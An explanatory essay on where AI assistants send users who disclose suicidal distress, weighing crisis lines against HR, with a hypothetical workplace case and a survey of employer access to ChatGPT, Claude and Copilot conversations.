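# When an AI hands a distressed user to a human: which human, and whose interests

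## How an AI system passes a distressed person to someone else

People often tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about their personal troubles. A distress disclosure is a statement to an AI system that reveals serious emotional suffering, with or without thoughts of suicide. The companies that develop these systems generally train them to respond by directing the user to other people. A hand-off is any step by which an AI system or its operator (the business or institution that deploys it to users) brings another human into a distressed user's situation. The recipient is the person or body that learns of the distress or that the system offers as the source of help.

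An AI system might pass a distressed user to a crisis line volunteer, her mother, a police officer or someone in her employer's personnel department. These people have different skills and answer to different people. Tests of chatbots can easily overlook these differences. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots and counted any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the chat as a referral, so advice to ring a hotline scored the same as advice to tell a friend.

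### How many people this concerns

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Around 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap.

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, from NPR, applied the 0.15% to 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. The user base has since grown, and in September *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reported more than one billion weekly users for OpenAI's products. If the share has held, that is about 1.5 million people a week.

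It may not have held. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved, and the figure covers only explicit signs. Nolan (2026), in *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready*, reported tests by mpathic, a company founded by clinical psychologists, in which leading models generally spotted direct suicide threats but did worse with hopelessness or withdrawal mentioned in passing. Nolan also cited a poll by the health policy organisation KFF, which found that 16% of US adults, and 28% of those under 30, had used a chatbot for mental health information in the past year. None of these figures separates people using a chatbot at home from people using one their employer provides.

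### Sophie Rottenberg

A death that NPR reported in detail shows the case for hand-offs most clearly. By the autumn of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg, 29, had left a job as a public health policy analyst in Washington and was living with her parents in Ithaca, New York. They knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a local therapist. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

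Months later, Rottenberg's best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry. She had told it about her suicidal thoughts, but her human therapist had no idea, according to her mother, Laura Reiley.

ChatGPT advised Rottenberg to see a professional and make a safety plan, and it gave her the number for the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, 988. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the lifeline. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's despair would have shown in her relationships with people, and her daughter might still be alive.

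That last belief is a mother's inference from one death, and nobody can test it. The log supports a narrower conclusion, that several people who could have helped were close at hand, including a therapist already treating her, and what she had told the chatbot never reached them. A phone number did not get that information to them. An alert to her parents or therapist might have, but she might also have written much less to the chatbot if she had expected it to send one.

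Her situation was not unusual in one respect. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had gone to a chatbot for comfort or advice. Most were already in treatment, and the most common reason they gave for turning to AI was not wanting to be a burden on other people. The more acute their condition, the less they wanted the system to escalate a crisis to outside help.

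### Distress, suicidal crisis and threats to others

The right recipient depends first on what the person has disclosed. Most distress involves no immediate danger. Someone who dreads Monday mornings or cannot stop crying after a divorce needs time and company, and perhaps treatment, so the right recipient is a friend or therapist rather than an ambulance crew.

Nepal and colleagues grade suicidal crisis by levels adapted from the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead, active ideation is thinking about killing oneself, and intent means that the person expects to act, with or without a specific plan. A crisis counsellor can help at any of these levels, but someone in immediate physical danger needs a person who can get to them. On its crisis support page, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, directs users in such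 danger to emergency services or the nearest emergency room.

The user's consent carries less weight when there is a threat to another person, because that person also needs protection. OpenAI made this distinction in August 2025, when it wrote that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

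Real messages mix these categories. A person may be suicidal and also furious with someone, and a hurried reader could mistake a complaint about a colleague for a threat against him and send the message to the wrong place.

### The steps of a hand-off

A hand-off begins when the system detects distress. The model holding the conversation may do this itself, or a separate classifier may. Anthropic describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. Detection also depends on companies choosing to look for distress. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Detection can now also draw on separate chats.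 According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises.

Suicidal crises are hard to detect partly because they are rare, a problem that better models do not entirely solve. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of users in suicidal crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, 1,500 people are in crisis, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them. It also flags about 9,985 of the others, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI says its own system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations. How much a false positive matters depends on who receives it. An unneeded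 message to a user's employer could harm her far more than an unneeded banner with a phone number, which would only irritate her briefly.

Human review partly addresses this problem. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read a flagged conversation in context and then dismiss it or pass it on for closer investigation. But the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that cannot keep up with the volume. Review also means that a stranger reads the disclosure before anyone who can help does. Many hand-offs skip review, since a chatbot can display a hotline number without a person's approval.

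The next step is to choose a recipient, which someone has usually done long before the conversation begins. The developer picks a default crisis service for each country, a teenager's account is linked to a parent, and a workplace operator can write standing instructions about where the assistant should send personal problems. Whoever wrote those instructions knew nothing about the particular user or who was causing her distress.

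The recipient may get anything from no information to a full transcript. OpenAI's alerts to parents are near the lower end, since parents cannot read the conversations and receive only what they need to support the teenager's safety. The AI company then has little say over what happens. A parent may listen or panic, and a manager may offer time off or start a file on the employee.

### Four modes

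Signposting means telling the user whom to contact without sending that contact any information. When Anthropic's systems detect possible suicidal thoughts in a conversation on Claude.ai, a banner directs the user to services such as 988 or Crisis Text Line, or to local equivalents outside the United States. The user decides whether to call and what to say. This is by far the most established mode. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, all 2,550 conversations produced a referral, 99.7% of them in the chatbot's first reply. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

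A referral works only if the user acts on it. In the audit, simulated users refused every referral. One chatbot stopped recommending outside help almost at once, while another continued through nearly all of ten refusals. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 2% asked about barriers to seeking it. Whiteside found the same question missing from Rottenberg's log.

Live connection puts the user in touch with a human immediately. The banner on Claude.ai comes close because one of its options is to chat with a trained professional, but the user still has to open that chat and start over with a stranger. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins public health school, described a fuller version to NPR, in which a trained person joins the existing conversation and asks what is going on.

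Notification means telling a third party about the user, with or without the user's consent. For example, OpenAI may notify a parent by email, text message or push notification if its systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress on a linked teenager's account. Both parent and teenager have to opt in to the link, as Fortune (2026) reported. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, lets adults nominate someone to receive a similar alert. Notification doesn't require the user to call anyone, but the alert may not be sent. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A parent who relies on the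 feature could easily assume that no alert means their child is fine.

Administrator access lets an organisation that pays for an AI system read its members' conversations. Unlike the other routes, it works without anyone detecting distress, choosing a recipient or deciding to hand anything off. A compliance officer searching an assistant's logs over a contract dispute might come across a colleague's account of wanting to die, three weeks after she wrote it. The officer has no training for this and was not trying to help, and the colleague may never find out that anyone saw it.

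One message can trigger several modes of handoff at once. For example, an assistant can show a user a confidential hotline while the conversation stays in a log that her employer can open.

### Who the recipients are

Two recipients in the table are connected to the workplace. An employee assistance programme (EAP) is an employer-funded service that offers employees short-term counselling and referral. Human resources (HR) is the department that handles hiring, pay, complaints and discipline.

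| Recipient | How the disclosure usually gets there | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Signposting or live connection | Talk with the person at once, at any hour |
| Clinician | Signposting, after which the user has to speak up | Assess the risk, treat the person, follow up over months |
| Chosen contact | Signposting, or notification by prior agreement | Call, visit, stay with the person |
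| Parent or school | Notification | Supervise a minor, arrange care |
| EAP | Signposting | Provide a few counselling sessions, refer the person onward |
| HR | Signposting, notification or administrator access | Change duties or reporting lines, grant leave, investigate a manager |
| Police | Notification | Reach someone in immediate danger, protect a person under threat |

### Dana

Dana is a hypothetical employee whose company provides an AI assistant for drafting and looking things up. While working late one night, she tells the assistant that she has been thinking about suicide, partly because of how her manager treats her. She doesn't mention a plan or a time.

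Dana's distress is easy to detect because she has stated it outright. Choosing who should receive her message is harder, because it signals a possible suicidal crisis and also makes a complaint about her manager, whom she names. A crisis counsellor can talk with her tonight but has no power over her manager. HR has that power, but its staff won't read anything until morning, and they work for the same employer as the manager. Her own doctor, if she has one, will learn nothing unless she makes an appointment and repeats everything. A counsellor from an employee assistance programme (EAP) might suit her well if she believes that what she says won't be passed on to her workplace.

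Her employer is the assistant's operator, so it may have already decided where the assistant sends her. If somebody at the company once instructed the assistant to send "wellbeing issues" to HR, it will point her there, and HR would also hear her manager's side.

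## Conflicts of interest in the person who receives the disclosure

Even a kind, experienced HR officer who acts quickly on Dana's message would have a conflict of interest, meaning another interest or duty that could work against the user's welfare. The company employs HR to serve its own interests, which may differ from Dana's.

In a 1993 work on conflicts of interest in medicine, the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished primary from secondary interests. A primary interest is whatever a professional's role exists to serve, such as a patient's health. A secondary interest is anything else that might sway the professional, such as money. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes Thompson's definition of a conflict as a set of conditions in which judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". A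 conflict therefore exists before anyone has done anything wrong. Thompson also noted that secondary interests are usually legitimate. HR ought to care about the company's legal bills, and that concern becomes a problem only if it affects a decision about whether Dana is safe.

According to the philosopher Michael Davis, a person has a conflict of interest when they exercise judgment on behalf of someone who relies on them to do so, and they have an interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. The main danger is unreliable judgment rather than corruption. Even an honest official who tries hard to resist the interest may not know how much it has already affected their reading of the facts.

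On a strict reading of Davis's account, an HR officer who puts the employer first has no conflict of interest, because the officer normally exercises judgment for the employer. The conflict appears when an assistant tells Dana that HR is there to help her. She then relies on the officer to judge what is good for her, but the company did not hire the officer to put her interests first.

To Dana, a conflict of interest can look much like other failings. A friend who panics and changes the subject is incompetent at this task, and training might help. A manager who wants to punish her for complaining has ill will toward her. A crisis counsellor who cannot move her to another team lacks authority. A skilled, well-meaning HR director with full authority over the case has none of these failings but still has a conflict of interest, which training will not remove.

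CEBE's *Conflict of Interest*, an entry in an encyclopedia of business ethics, gives the standard advice to avoid a conflict where possible and otherwise to declare it and, if possible, withdraw from the decision. An HR officer who has already read Dana's message can't easily withdraw. Whoever writes the assistant's instructions can avoid the problem beforehand by naming a different recipient.

### Dual loyalty

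Some professionals have obligations both to the person they are helping and to a third party, which ethicists call dual loyalty. An occupational physician, for example, examines employees on behalf of their employer. A warehouse worker with back pain may want treatment and a few weeks off, while the employer wants to know whether he can lift boxes on Monday. A common compromise is for the doctor to tell the employer what work the worker can do but not the diagnosis.

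*Divided Loyalties in Mental Healthcare*, an encyclopedia article, gives psychiatrists who work for the military or the state as classic examples of divided loyalty. A soldier who tells an army psychiatrist that he thinks about death is speaking to both a doctor and an officer whose superiors want to know if the soldier is fit to serve. Dubey (1967) warned in *The Military Psychiatrist as Social Engineer*, first given as a talk at a US Air Force symposium, that a diagnosis can look like a harmless choice of medical language and still have profound social consequences.

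The usual name for such a doctor is "double agent". Szasz (1967) used the phrase early on in *The psychiatrist as double agent*, and in 1978 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, put it in the title of a special report on psychiatrists in the service of the state. The position is risky for patients because they tell doctors things they would never tell a commander or a boss, and they may not realise that the doctor reports to one.

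EAP counsellors can be in a similar position, since the employer pays for the service. In *Detection and disclosure of workplace mental health challenges*, counsellors in India report that some employees expect them to repeat everything to HR, even after a promise of confidentiality.

HR staff are in a simpler position than any of these clinicians because Dana is not their patient or client. A company doctor works for the employer but also owes the patient some duties under medical ethics. If the assistant describes HR as a source of confidential support, Dana may wrongly assume that HR staff are loyal to her.

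### Institutional betrayal

Dana also depends on her employer for her income, which makes a bad response more damaging. Smith and Freyd's *Institutional Betrayal* uses the term for harm an institution does to someone who trusts or depends on it. The harm can come from action or inaction, and it can be a single incident or part of a pattern.

Smith and Freyd's main example is Lizzy Seeberg, a 19-year-old student who told University of Notre Dame police that one of the school's football players had sexually assaulted her. She died by suicide ten days later. The police did not interview the player until two weeks after her report, and a disciplinary hearing eventually found him not responsible. The university denied her parents access to the records of her complaint. Smith and Freyd treat the delay as a failure to act and the denial of the records as an action, and count both as betrayal.

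Some evidence suggests that betrayal does harm of its own. In earlier research, Smith and Freyd found higher rates of anxiety and dissociation where institutional betrayal had accompanied sexual violence. They also cite a study in which women veterans who had been sexually assaulted in the military reported more health problems than those assaulted only as civilians, even after the researchers allowed for the number of assaults. Military and civilian assaults differ in other ways, though, and this research concerns sexual violence, so it can only suggest what might happen to a distressed employee.

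HR could betray Dana by filing her message and doing nothing, or by using it as evidence that she can't cope with her job. The University of Oregon's *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage*, a page about Freyd's research, distinguishes practical harm from psychological harm. For Dana, the practical harm might be losing her job, and the psychological harm might come from learning that HR used her message against her.

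This could happen even if she didn't trust HR, because in Smith and Freyd's account dependence is enough. They also argue that people who need a relationship have a reason not to notice mistreatment within it. If they are right, it is unwise to rely on a distressed employee to realize that HR may be the wrong place to go.

### Three questions about any recipient

These ideas lead to three questions:

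- To whom does the recipient owe duties?
- What power does the recipient have over the user?
- What can the recipient pass on, or have to reveal?

The question about duties comes from the concept of dual loyalty, and the question about power comes from institutional betrayal, because a recipient with no control over the user's job, home or freedom may let her down but has little means of punishing her. What happens to the information matters even when the recipient is entirely on the user's side. A close friend at work can't demote Dana and has no duty to report her, but might gossip, and a court could order even a discreet friend to testify.

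In Dana's case, HR is a poor choice on every question. Its staff owe their duties to the employer, and because they advise on pay, leave and dismissal, they can influence most of what she could lose. They also usually can't promise secrecy. If HR treats her message as a complaint, fairness will probably require someone to tell the manager the substance of it so that the manager can respond. The company's lawyers may read the file, and if Dana ever sues, a court may order the company to hand it over.

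HR would also do better to handle the risk to Dana separately from her accusation against a colleague. Someone who doubts the accusation could take her suicidal thoughts as a sign that she is unreliable, and anyone who would rather avoid an investigation has a motive to read her message that way, perhaps without realizing it. Davis had this kind of unreliable judgment in mind.

### What disclosure can cost an employee

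Researchers have measured some of the harm from disclosure with correspondence experiments. They send fictitious applications to real employers, vary one detail and count the replies. Employers don't know they are taking part, so they have no reason to behave better than usual.

*The stigma of mental illness in the labor market* (Hipes, Lucas and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a sample of 635. The researchers invented a well-qualified man who applied for software jobs advertised on Craigslist after six months out of work. He attributed the gap to either mental illness or a physical injury. *Job applicants with a history of mental illness suffer in the labor market* (Hipes, 2016) reports that about 15% of the applications that mentioned mental illness got a callback, compared with about 22% of those that mentioned an injury. The gap was equally long in both cases, so the difference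 must come from the illness and not the absence. The researchers had expected a smaller penalty for jobs done mostly from home, where colleagues would rarely meet him, but did not find one.

For *First depressed, then discriminated against?* (2016), Baert, De Visschere and colleagues sent 288 sets of three job applications to Belgian employers. In each set, one candidate had just become unemployed, one had been out of work for a year and disclosed depression as the reason, and one had been out for a year and gave no reason. The candidate who disclosed depression was about 34% less likely to get an interview than the newly unemployed one. But the candidate who gave no reason did not do significantly better than the one who disclosed depression, so much of the penalty may be for the year out of work. The effect came from the male candidates.

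A larger Norwegian experiment found an effect in the same direction. In *The mark of mental health problems* (2021), Bjørnshagen sent paired applications to 699 employers. The applicant who said a past break was due to mental health problems was about 27% less likely to get an interview.

The hiring penalty varies widely. *Disability discrimination in hiring*, by Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, reviews 69 experiments published up to January 2025. In one from Hong Kong, 13% of formerly depressed applicants got a callback, compared with 36% of applicants without a disability. Two early studies found large gaps but may have been too small to rule out chance. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which applicants with a mental disability received around 40% fewer positive replies, a reduction similar to that for applicants with a physical disability. Another team found that in 90% of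 cases, generative AI models screening applications favored candidates who did not mention depression, so software may have the same bias.

Dana already has a job, and her employer knows her work, so these figures may not apply to her. Philippe Sterkens and colleagues studied a situation closer to hers in *Why making promotion after a burnout is like boiling the ocean* (2022). They asked about 400 managers to assess fictional employees for promotion. Employees who had returned after burnout scored 34% lower than employees with no break in their record. According to Contexts' *Burnout Torches Promotion Possibilities*, the managers were American and British, and the candidates were up for an internal vacancy.

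The managers thought that people who had burned out were less able to lead, handle stress and set an example, and also less likely to find another job. Together these beliefs explained almost half of the effect. The belief about finding another job is particularly bad for the employee, because a company has less reason to promote someone it thinks can't leave. Still, the managers were rating imaginary employees, with no consequences for themselves, and managers may treat people they know more generously.

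Surveys of real employees are more encouraging. The *NAMI / Ipsos Workplace Mental Health Survey* (2026), by the polling firm Ipsos and the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, covered 2,153 full-time employees at American companies with at least 100 staff. In the detailed results, 81% were satisfied with their manager's emotional support over personal issues, and 9% had ever felt that people at work discriminated against them or looked down on them because of their mental health. Many of the others may have had nothing to disclose or may have kept it to themselves, so the 9% does not measure the risk of disclosing.

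The question about managers' support used a death in the family and illness as examples, and neither is the manager's fault. It is harder to tell a manager that the job itself is causing harm. In the same poll, 38% said that the demands of work had harmed their mental health in the past year, but only 15% had told a manager so. Among people who manage others, 46% worried that talking about mental health would hurt their careers, compared with 39% of other employees, perhaps because managers know how such decisions are made.

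Disclosure does help some people. *Disclosure of Mental Health Problems or Suicidality at Work*, a systematic review, includes workers who received good support and empathy after disclosing. *Disclosing non-visible disabilities in educational workplaces* reviews 17 studies of schools and universities, where some employees promptly got adjustments that met their needs. But the experiences in that review were more often bad than good. In Britain, a minority of employers respond to a disclosure with disciplinary action, demotion or dismissal, according to Wolfgang Seidl of Mercer, a consultancy that sponsored a YouGov survey on mental health at work. HRreview reported his comments.

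*Workers' Decisions to Disclose a Mental Health Issue to Managers* reports a survey in which about three quarters of workers with a mental health problem had told their manager. Of those who had not, 84% described staying silent as a positive experience, most often because they preferred to deal with the problem alone. The few who regretted it most often blamed the lack of support. But workers who stayed silent can't know how their managers would have reacted, and those who spoke up were probably the ones who expected sympathy.

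Most people in these surveys chose whom to tell, when, and how much to say. An employee whose assistant alerts HR has made none of those choices, so she may well fare worse than they did.

### The case against HR as the default recipient

The argument against sending distressed employees to HR by default runs as follows:

1. A default recipient has to be safe for users whose circumstances the system does not know.
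2. For many distressed employees, work is part of the cause, and the person responsible may be a colleague of whoever reads the message.
3. HR staff owe their duties to the employer, have influence over the employee's job and can pass on what they learn.
4. Disclosing a mental health problem at work sometimes damages a career, and nobody can take the disclosure back.
5. Someone outside the company can give the urgent help, and the employee can still go to HR later.
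6. The default recipient should therefore be someone outside the company's chain of command, with HR as an option that the employee can choose.

The order matters a great deal because Dana can't take back a message once it has gone to HR. If she calls a crisis line tonight, she can still go to HR next week.

The claim that work is often part of the cause has the weakest evidence. The 38% in the NAMI/Ipsos poll reported any harm from the demands of work, which is far milder than thinking about suicide, and nobody has published a comparable figure for people who confide in a workplace assistant. But the argument holds even if work is a cause in only a minority of cases, as long as those cases are fairly common and hard to tell apart from the rest. Dana names her manager in her message, while another employee in the same position might say only that she can't go on.

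The argument is also stronger against some kinds of hand-off than others. An assistant that lists HR alongside a crisis line and a doctor does little harm, because the employee can ignore that option. Naming HR alone is worse, since she may conclude that no other help exists. Notifying HR without her consent exposes her to all the risks at once.

#### Only the employer can change her job

A crisis counsellor may get Dana through the night, but only her employer can move her to another team, reduce her workload or remove the manager. Staying silent also carries risks. *When Employee Mental Health Deteriorates*, a study of leadership and sickness absence, points out that a manager who doesn't know about an illness may mistake poor performance for laziness and apply more pressure. In HR Law Canada's *Why employees hesitate to disclose mental health concerns* (2025), researchers who surveyed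 1,232 Canadian and US employees warn that people who don't disclose often miss out on adjustments and support, which can worsen their condition and even increase their risk of losing the job.

All this is a good reason for the assistant to tell Dana what HR can do, but a much weaker reason to send HR her message, because HR doesn't need everything in it. She can report how her manager treats her without mentioning suicide. In many places she can also take sick leave with a doctor's note that says little or nothing about the diagnosis. The assistant could help her draft the complaint. She might want to include her suicidal thoughts so that HR treats the matter as urgent, but that should be her decision, ideally made after talking to a doctor, a lawyer or a union representative.

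#### HR staff have professional standards

Professional bodies for HR, such as the CIPD in Britain and SHRM in the United States, tell members in their codes of conduct to protect confidential information. A conscientious HR officer could limit access to Dana's file and make sure that whoever supports her is not also investigating her complaint. In a large company this would remove some of the danger.

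It would not change whom the officer works for. Confidentiality in HR generally means sharing information only with the people at the company who need it, and in a dispute those people may include the manager's boss and the company's lawyers. In a small company, one person may have to support Dana, investigate her complaint and advise the owner on whether to keep her. Employees seem to recognize this conflict. More than 80% of those in the NAMI/Ipsos poll thought HR should be responsible for making people comfortable discussing mental health at work, but only 39% said they would be comfortable discussing it with HR.

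Only 28% of the managers in the poll had received training from their employer in how to talk about mental health with their teams. Training more of them would not resolve the conflict of interest either.

#### Employers benefit from healthy employees

Replacing people is expensive, and so is long sick leave. An employer that helps Dana recover keeps someone who knows the work. The company's interests and the employee's probably coincide in most cases, which may be one reason many disclosures go well.

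Those interests diverge when the manager is worth more to the company than the employee, or when the employee might have a legal claim or would be easy to replace. Dana's message already raises the possibility of a claim. An employer can also want a healthy workforce without wanting to keep or promote someone who has been ill. The managers in the burnout experiment had no reason to want unhealthy staff, but they still marked down the people who had recovered.

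## Who can read what employees tell an AI system at work

Dana's employer could read her message through administrator access even if the assistant never mentions HR. How easily the employer can do this depends on the product, the subscription and the settings.

Employers mostly want access to employees' AI conversations for ordinary reasons. Banks have to keep records of staff communications, companies in a lawsuit have to preserve evidence, and security teams look for leaked trade secrets. A message about suicide is stored with all the other messages.

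### ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, administrators of ChatGPT accounts provided by an employer or school may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete users' data, including prompts, uploaded files, ChatGPT's answers and past conversations. The organization's contract with OpenAI and its internal policies apply to these accounts instead of OpenAI's consumer privacy policy.

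According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI's enterprise privacy page stated on 22 May 2026 that within an organisation "only end users can view their conversations", but by 28 May it stated that administrators "can view, access, export, and delete end user conversations". OpenAI also gave administrators, instead of individual users, control over how long conversations are kept, and gave itself more room to keep deleted conversations beyond 30 days where reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm.

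The new wording probably gave large employers little new power. *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (OpenAI, 2024) had already announced a tool that gave the owners of a workspace (an organisation's shared ChatGPT account) a time-stamped record of conversations. The old sentence may have been only about what colleagues could see inside the app, but an employee who checked the privacy page in early 2026 before confiding in ChatGPT could easily have misunderstood who could read their conversations.

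That tool is now part of OpenAI's Compliance Platform, available on the Enterprise and Edu plans. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only a workspace owner, not an ordinary administrator, can grant permission to retrieve conversation messages. With that permission, the employer's software can download messages and feed them into other systems, including eDiscovery tools, which lawyers use to find and export electronic evidence. The platform keeps its logs for 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously. The logs include chats that an employee has locked with a PIN. Deleting a chat would presumably not remove a copy that the employer had already downloaded.

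OpenAI's pages are less clear about who can read employees' chats at smaller companies on the cheaper Business plan. *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that other members do not automatically see a user's chats, that usage analytics do not let administrators read them, and that the plan has no data export. But OpenAI's notice for managed accounts lists Business among the plans whose administrators may have access.

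### Claude

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation names a Primary Owner to manage the account. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* warns users that this person can request exports that may contain their conversations. *Export your organization's data* explains that these exports leave out anything a user has already deleted. If Dana deleted her message the same night, a later export would not contain it.

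Enterprise customers have a more powerful option, Anthropic's *Compliance API*, which lets their security, legal and compliance teams retrieve or delete chats and files. These teams can also retrieve transcripts from Claude's coding tool, browser extension, Slack version and add-ins for office software. Only the Primary Owner can switch this on, and Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* notes that ordinary administrators don't see the settings page. This limits how many people can look, but Dana may not know who they are, and in a small company the Primary Owner could be her manager.

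Anthropic also offers "inference hooks", which send prompts to the employer's own security server before Claude processes them. The server can block a prompt. If it blocked Dana's message, Claude could not offer her a crisis line.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, including Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft stores an employee's prompts and Copilot's responses in her mailbox, where the employer can search for them with Purview, Microsoft's security and compliance tools. An investigator selects the mailbox, filters for Copilot activity and exports the results. The employer can also stop Microsoft from deleting the stored conversations. If several retention rules apply to the same conversation, the longest one applies.

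Microsoft Purview also records prompts and responses in an audit log, and auditing is on by default. Administrators with a specific permission can read the text.

All this access is passive, so Dana's message may sit unread for years unless someone investigates her or her manager. Other Purview tools scan messages as they arrive and show selected ones to a human reviewer.

### From Dana's message to a reviewer

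Suppose Dana typed her message into Copilot and her employer uses Communication Compliance, the part of Purview that scans staff messages for misconduct and breaches of regulations.

An administrator first creates a policy, often from a template, and chooses whose messages to check, where to look, what to look for and who reviews the results. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance lists a template for inappropriate content with classifiers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. By default, the template covers Teams and Viva Engage, Microsoft's workplace social network. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Create and manage communication compliance policies* describes it as a preview feature that covers only Teams.

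The template for Copilot has different classifiers, which check for attempts to manipulate the AI and for protected material such as copyrighted text, but not for self-harm. The template that does check for self-harm doesn't cover Copilot, so with the standard settings, neither template should catch Dana's message.

An administrator can change this. Microsoft explains how to add Copilot to an existing policy, and lists "content safety classifiers for Teams" among the features available for Copilot conversations. It is unclear from that phrase whether the self-harm classifier works on Copilot prompts, and how well. An employer can also review conversations without using classifiers. Microsoft suggests that organisations new to AI might want to review every AI conversation for a while to see how people use the tools. If the administrator sets the review rate to 100% and leaves the conditions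 blank, every message Dana types to Copilot goes to the reviewers.

Once a policy flags Dana's message, it appears in a list of pending items. The tool replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, but the reviewer sees the full text. She has named her manager, so a reviewer who knows the team might easily work out who she is. The reviewer may well know the team, since Microsoft suggests compliance officers, risk officers and HR staff as possible reviewers for messages that employees report.

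A reviewer may not see an employee's message right away. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, an alert generally combines several matches, and the system emails the reviewer only when there are enough of them. A single late-night message about suicide might therefore stay unread in the list until somebody happens to open it.

When reviewers do open it, they have these main options:

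- close the item, or mark it as a mistake by the classifier
- tag it as compliant, noncompliant or questionable
- email the employee a warning notice
- ask another reviewer to look at it
- open an eDiscovery case, in which the system automatically fills in the name of the person whose data it is
- run an automated process that notifies the employee's manager.

The last option could be disastrous for Dana, and none of the options refers her to a counsellor. A sensible reviewer could still phone her or call for help, and an employer could write a notice that offers a crisis line instead of a warning, but the tool does not prompt them to. The tool keeps a copy of the message for a year by default, and the employer can extend this to seven years.

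These choices suit a tool meant to catch harassment, leaks and financial misconduct. Microsoft describes it as an "insider risk solution", meaning it protects the organisation from its own staff. The February guidance treats stress at work partly as a warning sign, because stressed employees may behave maliciously, and mentions sabotage and leaks. Employers can connect the tool to another Purview product that monitors risky employees. In one version of this connection, that product starts monitoring anyone who sends five messages within 24 hours that the classifiers label as threats, harassment or discrimination. An employee telling a friend at work how much she hates her manager might send five such messages in an evening.

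Microsoft's tool has some real safeguards. It takes no action until a human has reviewed the message, restricts who can see what, and logs what reviewers do. A reviewer who reads Dana's message in time might save her life. It is unknown how many employers scan Copilot chats for self-harm, how quickly reviewers read flagged messages, or how often anyone offers help in response. Whether a flagged message means the employer legally "knows" about the danger is a separate question.

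### Work assistants, wellbeing chatbots and personal accounts

Dana might have told the same thing to a wellbeing chatbot her employer bought for its staff, or to her own ChatGPT account on a work laptop. The table compares these with a general work assistant.

| Setting | Who holds the conversation | Who may read it | Could a court order someone to produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General work assistant | The AI provider on the employer's behalf, and the employer if it makes copies | Account owners and authorised legal, security or compliance staff | Yes, usually the employer |
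| Wellbeing chatbot bought by the employer | Usually the vendor | Some of the vendor's staff; the employer normally gets only group statistics, depending on the contract | Often, the vendor or the employee, though health privacy law may limit it |
| Personal account on a work device | The AI provider, and the employer if its monitoring software captures the text | The employee, some of the provider's staff, and the employer's security staff if they captured it | Yes, the employee, or the employer if it has a copy |

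Courts generally treat chats on a work account much like work email. In US federal lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents that the other possesses or controls, and an employer controls its staff's work accounts. If Dana sued over her manager's behaviour and asked for compensation for emotional distress, her state of mind would become part of the case. The company's lawyers could then search her chats for other causes of her distress, such as a divorce or an earlier depression. The chats might also help her by showing that she described her manager's behaviour long before she thought of suing.

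A conversation with a therapist has much stronger protection. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot force the disclosure of confidential communications between a patient and a licensed psychotherapist during treatment. A chatbot has no licence, so someone who uses it as a therapist probably can't rely on that rule.

What an employer can learn from a wellbeing chatbot depends largely on its contract with the vendor. Vendors typically promise to give employers only group statistics, but statistics about a team of four may reveal who is struggling. An employee would also want to know whether the vendor ever alerts the employer about a named person in a crisis. In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers such a chatbot only if a health plan, a healthcare provider, or a company working for one of them provides it. A human counsellor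 in an employee assistance programme (EAP) works under different confidentiality rules, even if the employer offers both services in the same app.

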